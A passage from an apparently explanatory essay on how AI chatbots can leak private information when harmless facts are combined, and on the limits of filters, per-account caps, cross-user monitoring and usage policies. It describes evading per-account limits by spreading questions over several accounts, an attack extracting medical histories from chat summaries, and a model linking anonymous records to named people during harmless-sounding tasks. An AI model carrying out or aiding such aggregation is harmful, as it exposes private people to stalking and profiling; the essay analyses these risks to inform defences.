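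There is no comparable threshold for facts. The three answers about Halden share no text with any protected work, and none of them mentions a glucose sensor, so a filter that checked each answer separately would have no basis for blocking any of them.

Blocking a name is simpler but also affects other people who share it. In late 2024, ChatGPT would break off instead of writing the name "David Mayer", and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. If a chatbot describes 39 of Halden's employees but refuses to discuss the fortieth, the user also learns from the refusal that something is unusual about that person. Refusing to list the staff of any small firm would hide her better, but it would also turn away customers who only want to know whom to call.

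### Limits over a session or an account

Because the harm comes from combining facts, a provider could limit how many related facts a user can collect. It could stop answering after five questions about one firm's staff, or have a second model check whether the next answer, combined with the conversation so far, would complete something sensitive. The theory-of-mind and consensus defences worked this way and blocked about 90% of attacks, but their instructions specified the dangerous combination in advance.

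A numerical limit also stops people with good reasons to ask many questions about related entities, such as a recruiter, a journalist or a fan listing a novel's characters. The limit is easy to avoid, too. If each account gets five answers, someone can cover Halden's 40 employees with eight accounts, or fewer if they also use a competitor's chatbot.

To detect someone spreading questions across several accounts, a provider would have to check identities or compare conversations across users. Either would create a sensitive collection of data about users, who tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Someone who asks many questions about one family may be a stalker or a relative worried about an inheritance, and the provider would have to read the conversation closely to tell which.

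Analysing users' chats without exposing anyone is hard. Providers already group chats and publish summaries of what people ask about, after removing names and having models check for private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Anthropic's system with artificial medical chats and found that an outside attacker could extract a person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, despite several layers of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and described protections it was exploring. It has since reported that outside testers could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit did not adequately rule out their attack.

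Differential privacy can protect people in such summaries, particularly with a cap like Razeghi's on each user's contribution. But a summary that hides each individual also hides the person who is building a profile. The provider could learn from it that more people are compiling staff lists this month, but not whose accounts to limit.

### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid attempts to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy bars the unauthorised collection of private information, such as health data and contact details that are not public. Both policies apply to users, so to enforce them the companies must notice what users do across many questions.

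OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, a model that can browse the web should avoid helping a malicious user accumulate sensitive information about someone, even if every piece is public. If a user asks for everything about a private person, the model should first ask who the person is and why the user wants to know. These questions may deter a casual user, but a stalker can claim to be an old friend. Models also miss some cases, as when Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to named people during tasks that sounded harmless.

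These rules apply only to private or sensitive information, and the facts about Halden are neither. An engineer's employer, city and past projects are ordinary professional details, so a competitor who asks the three questions probably breaks no rule.

People can ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers, and the company weighs each request against the public interest. Each of the eight engineers would have to apply separately, and the request form would not help Halden.
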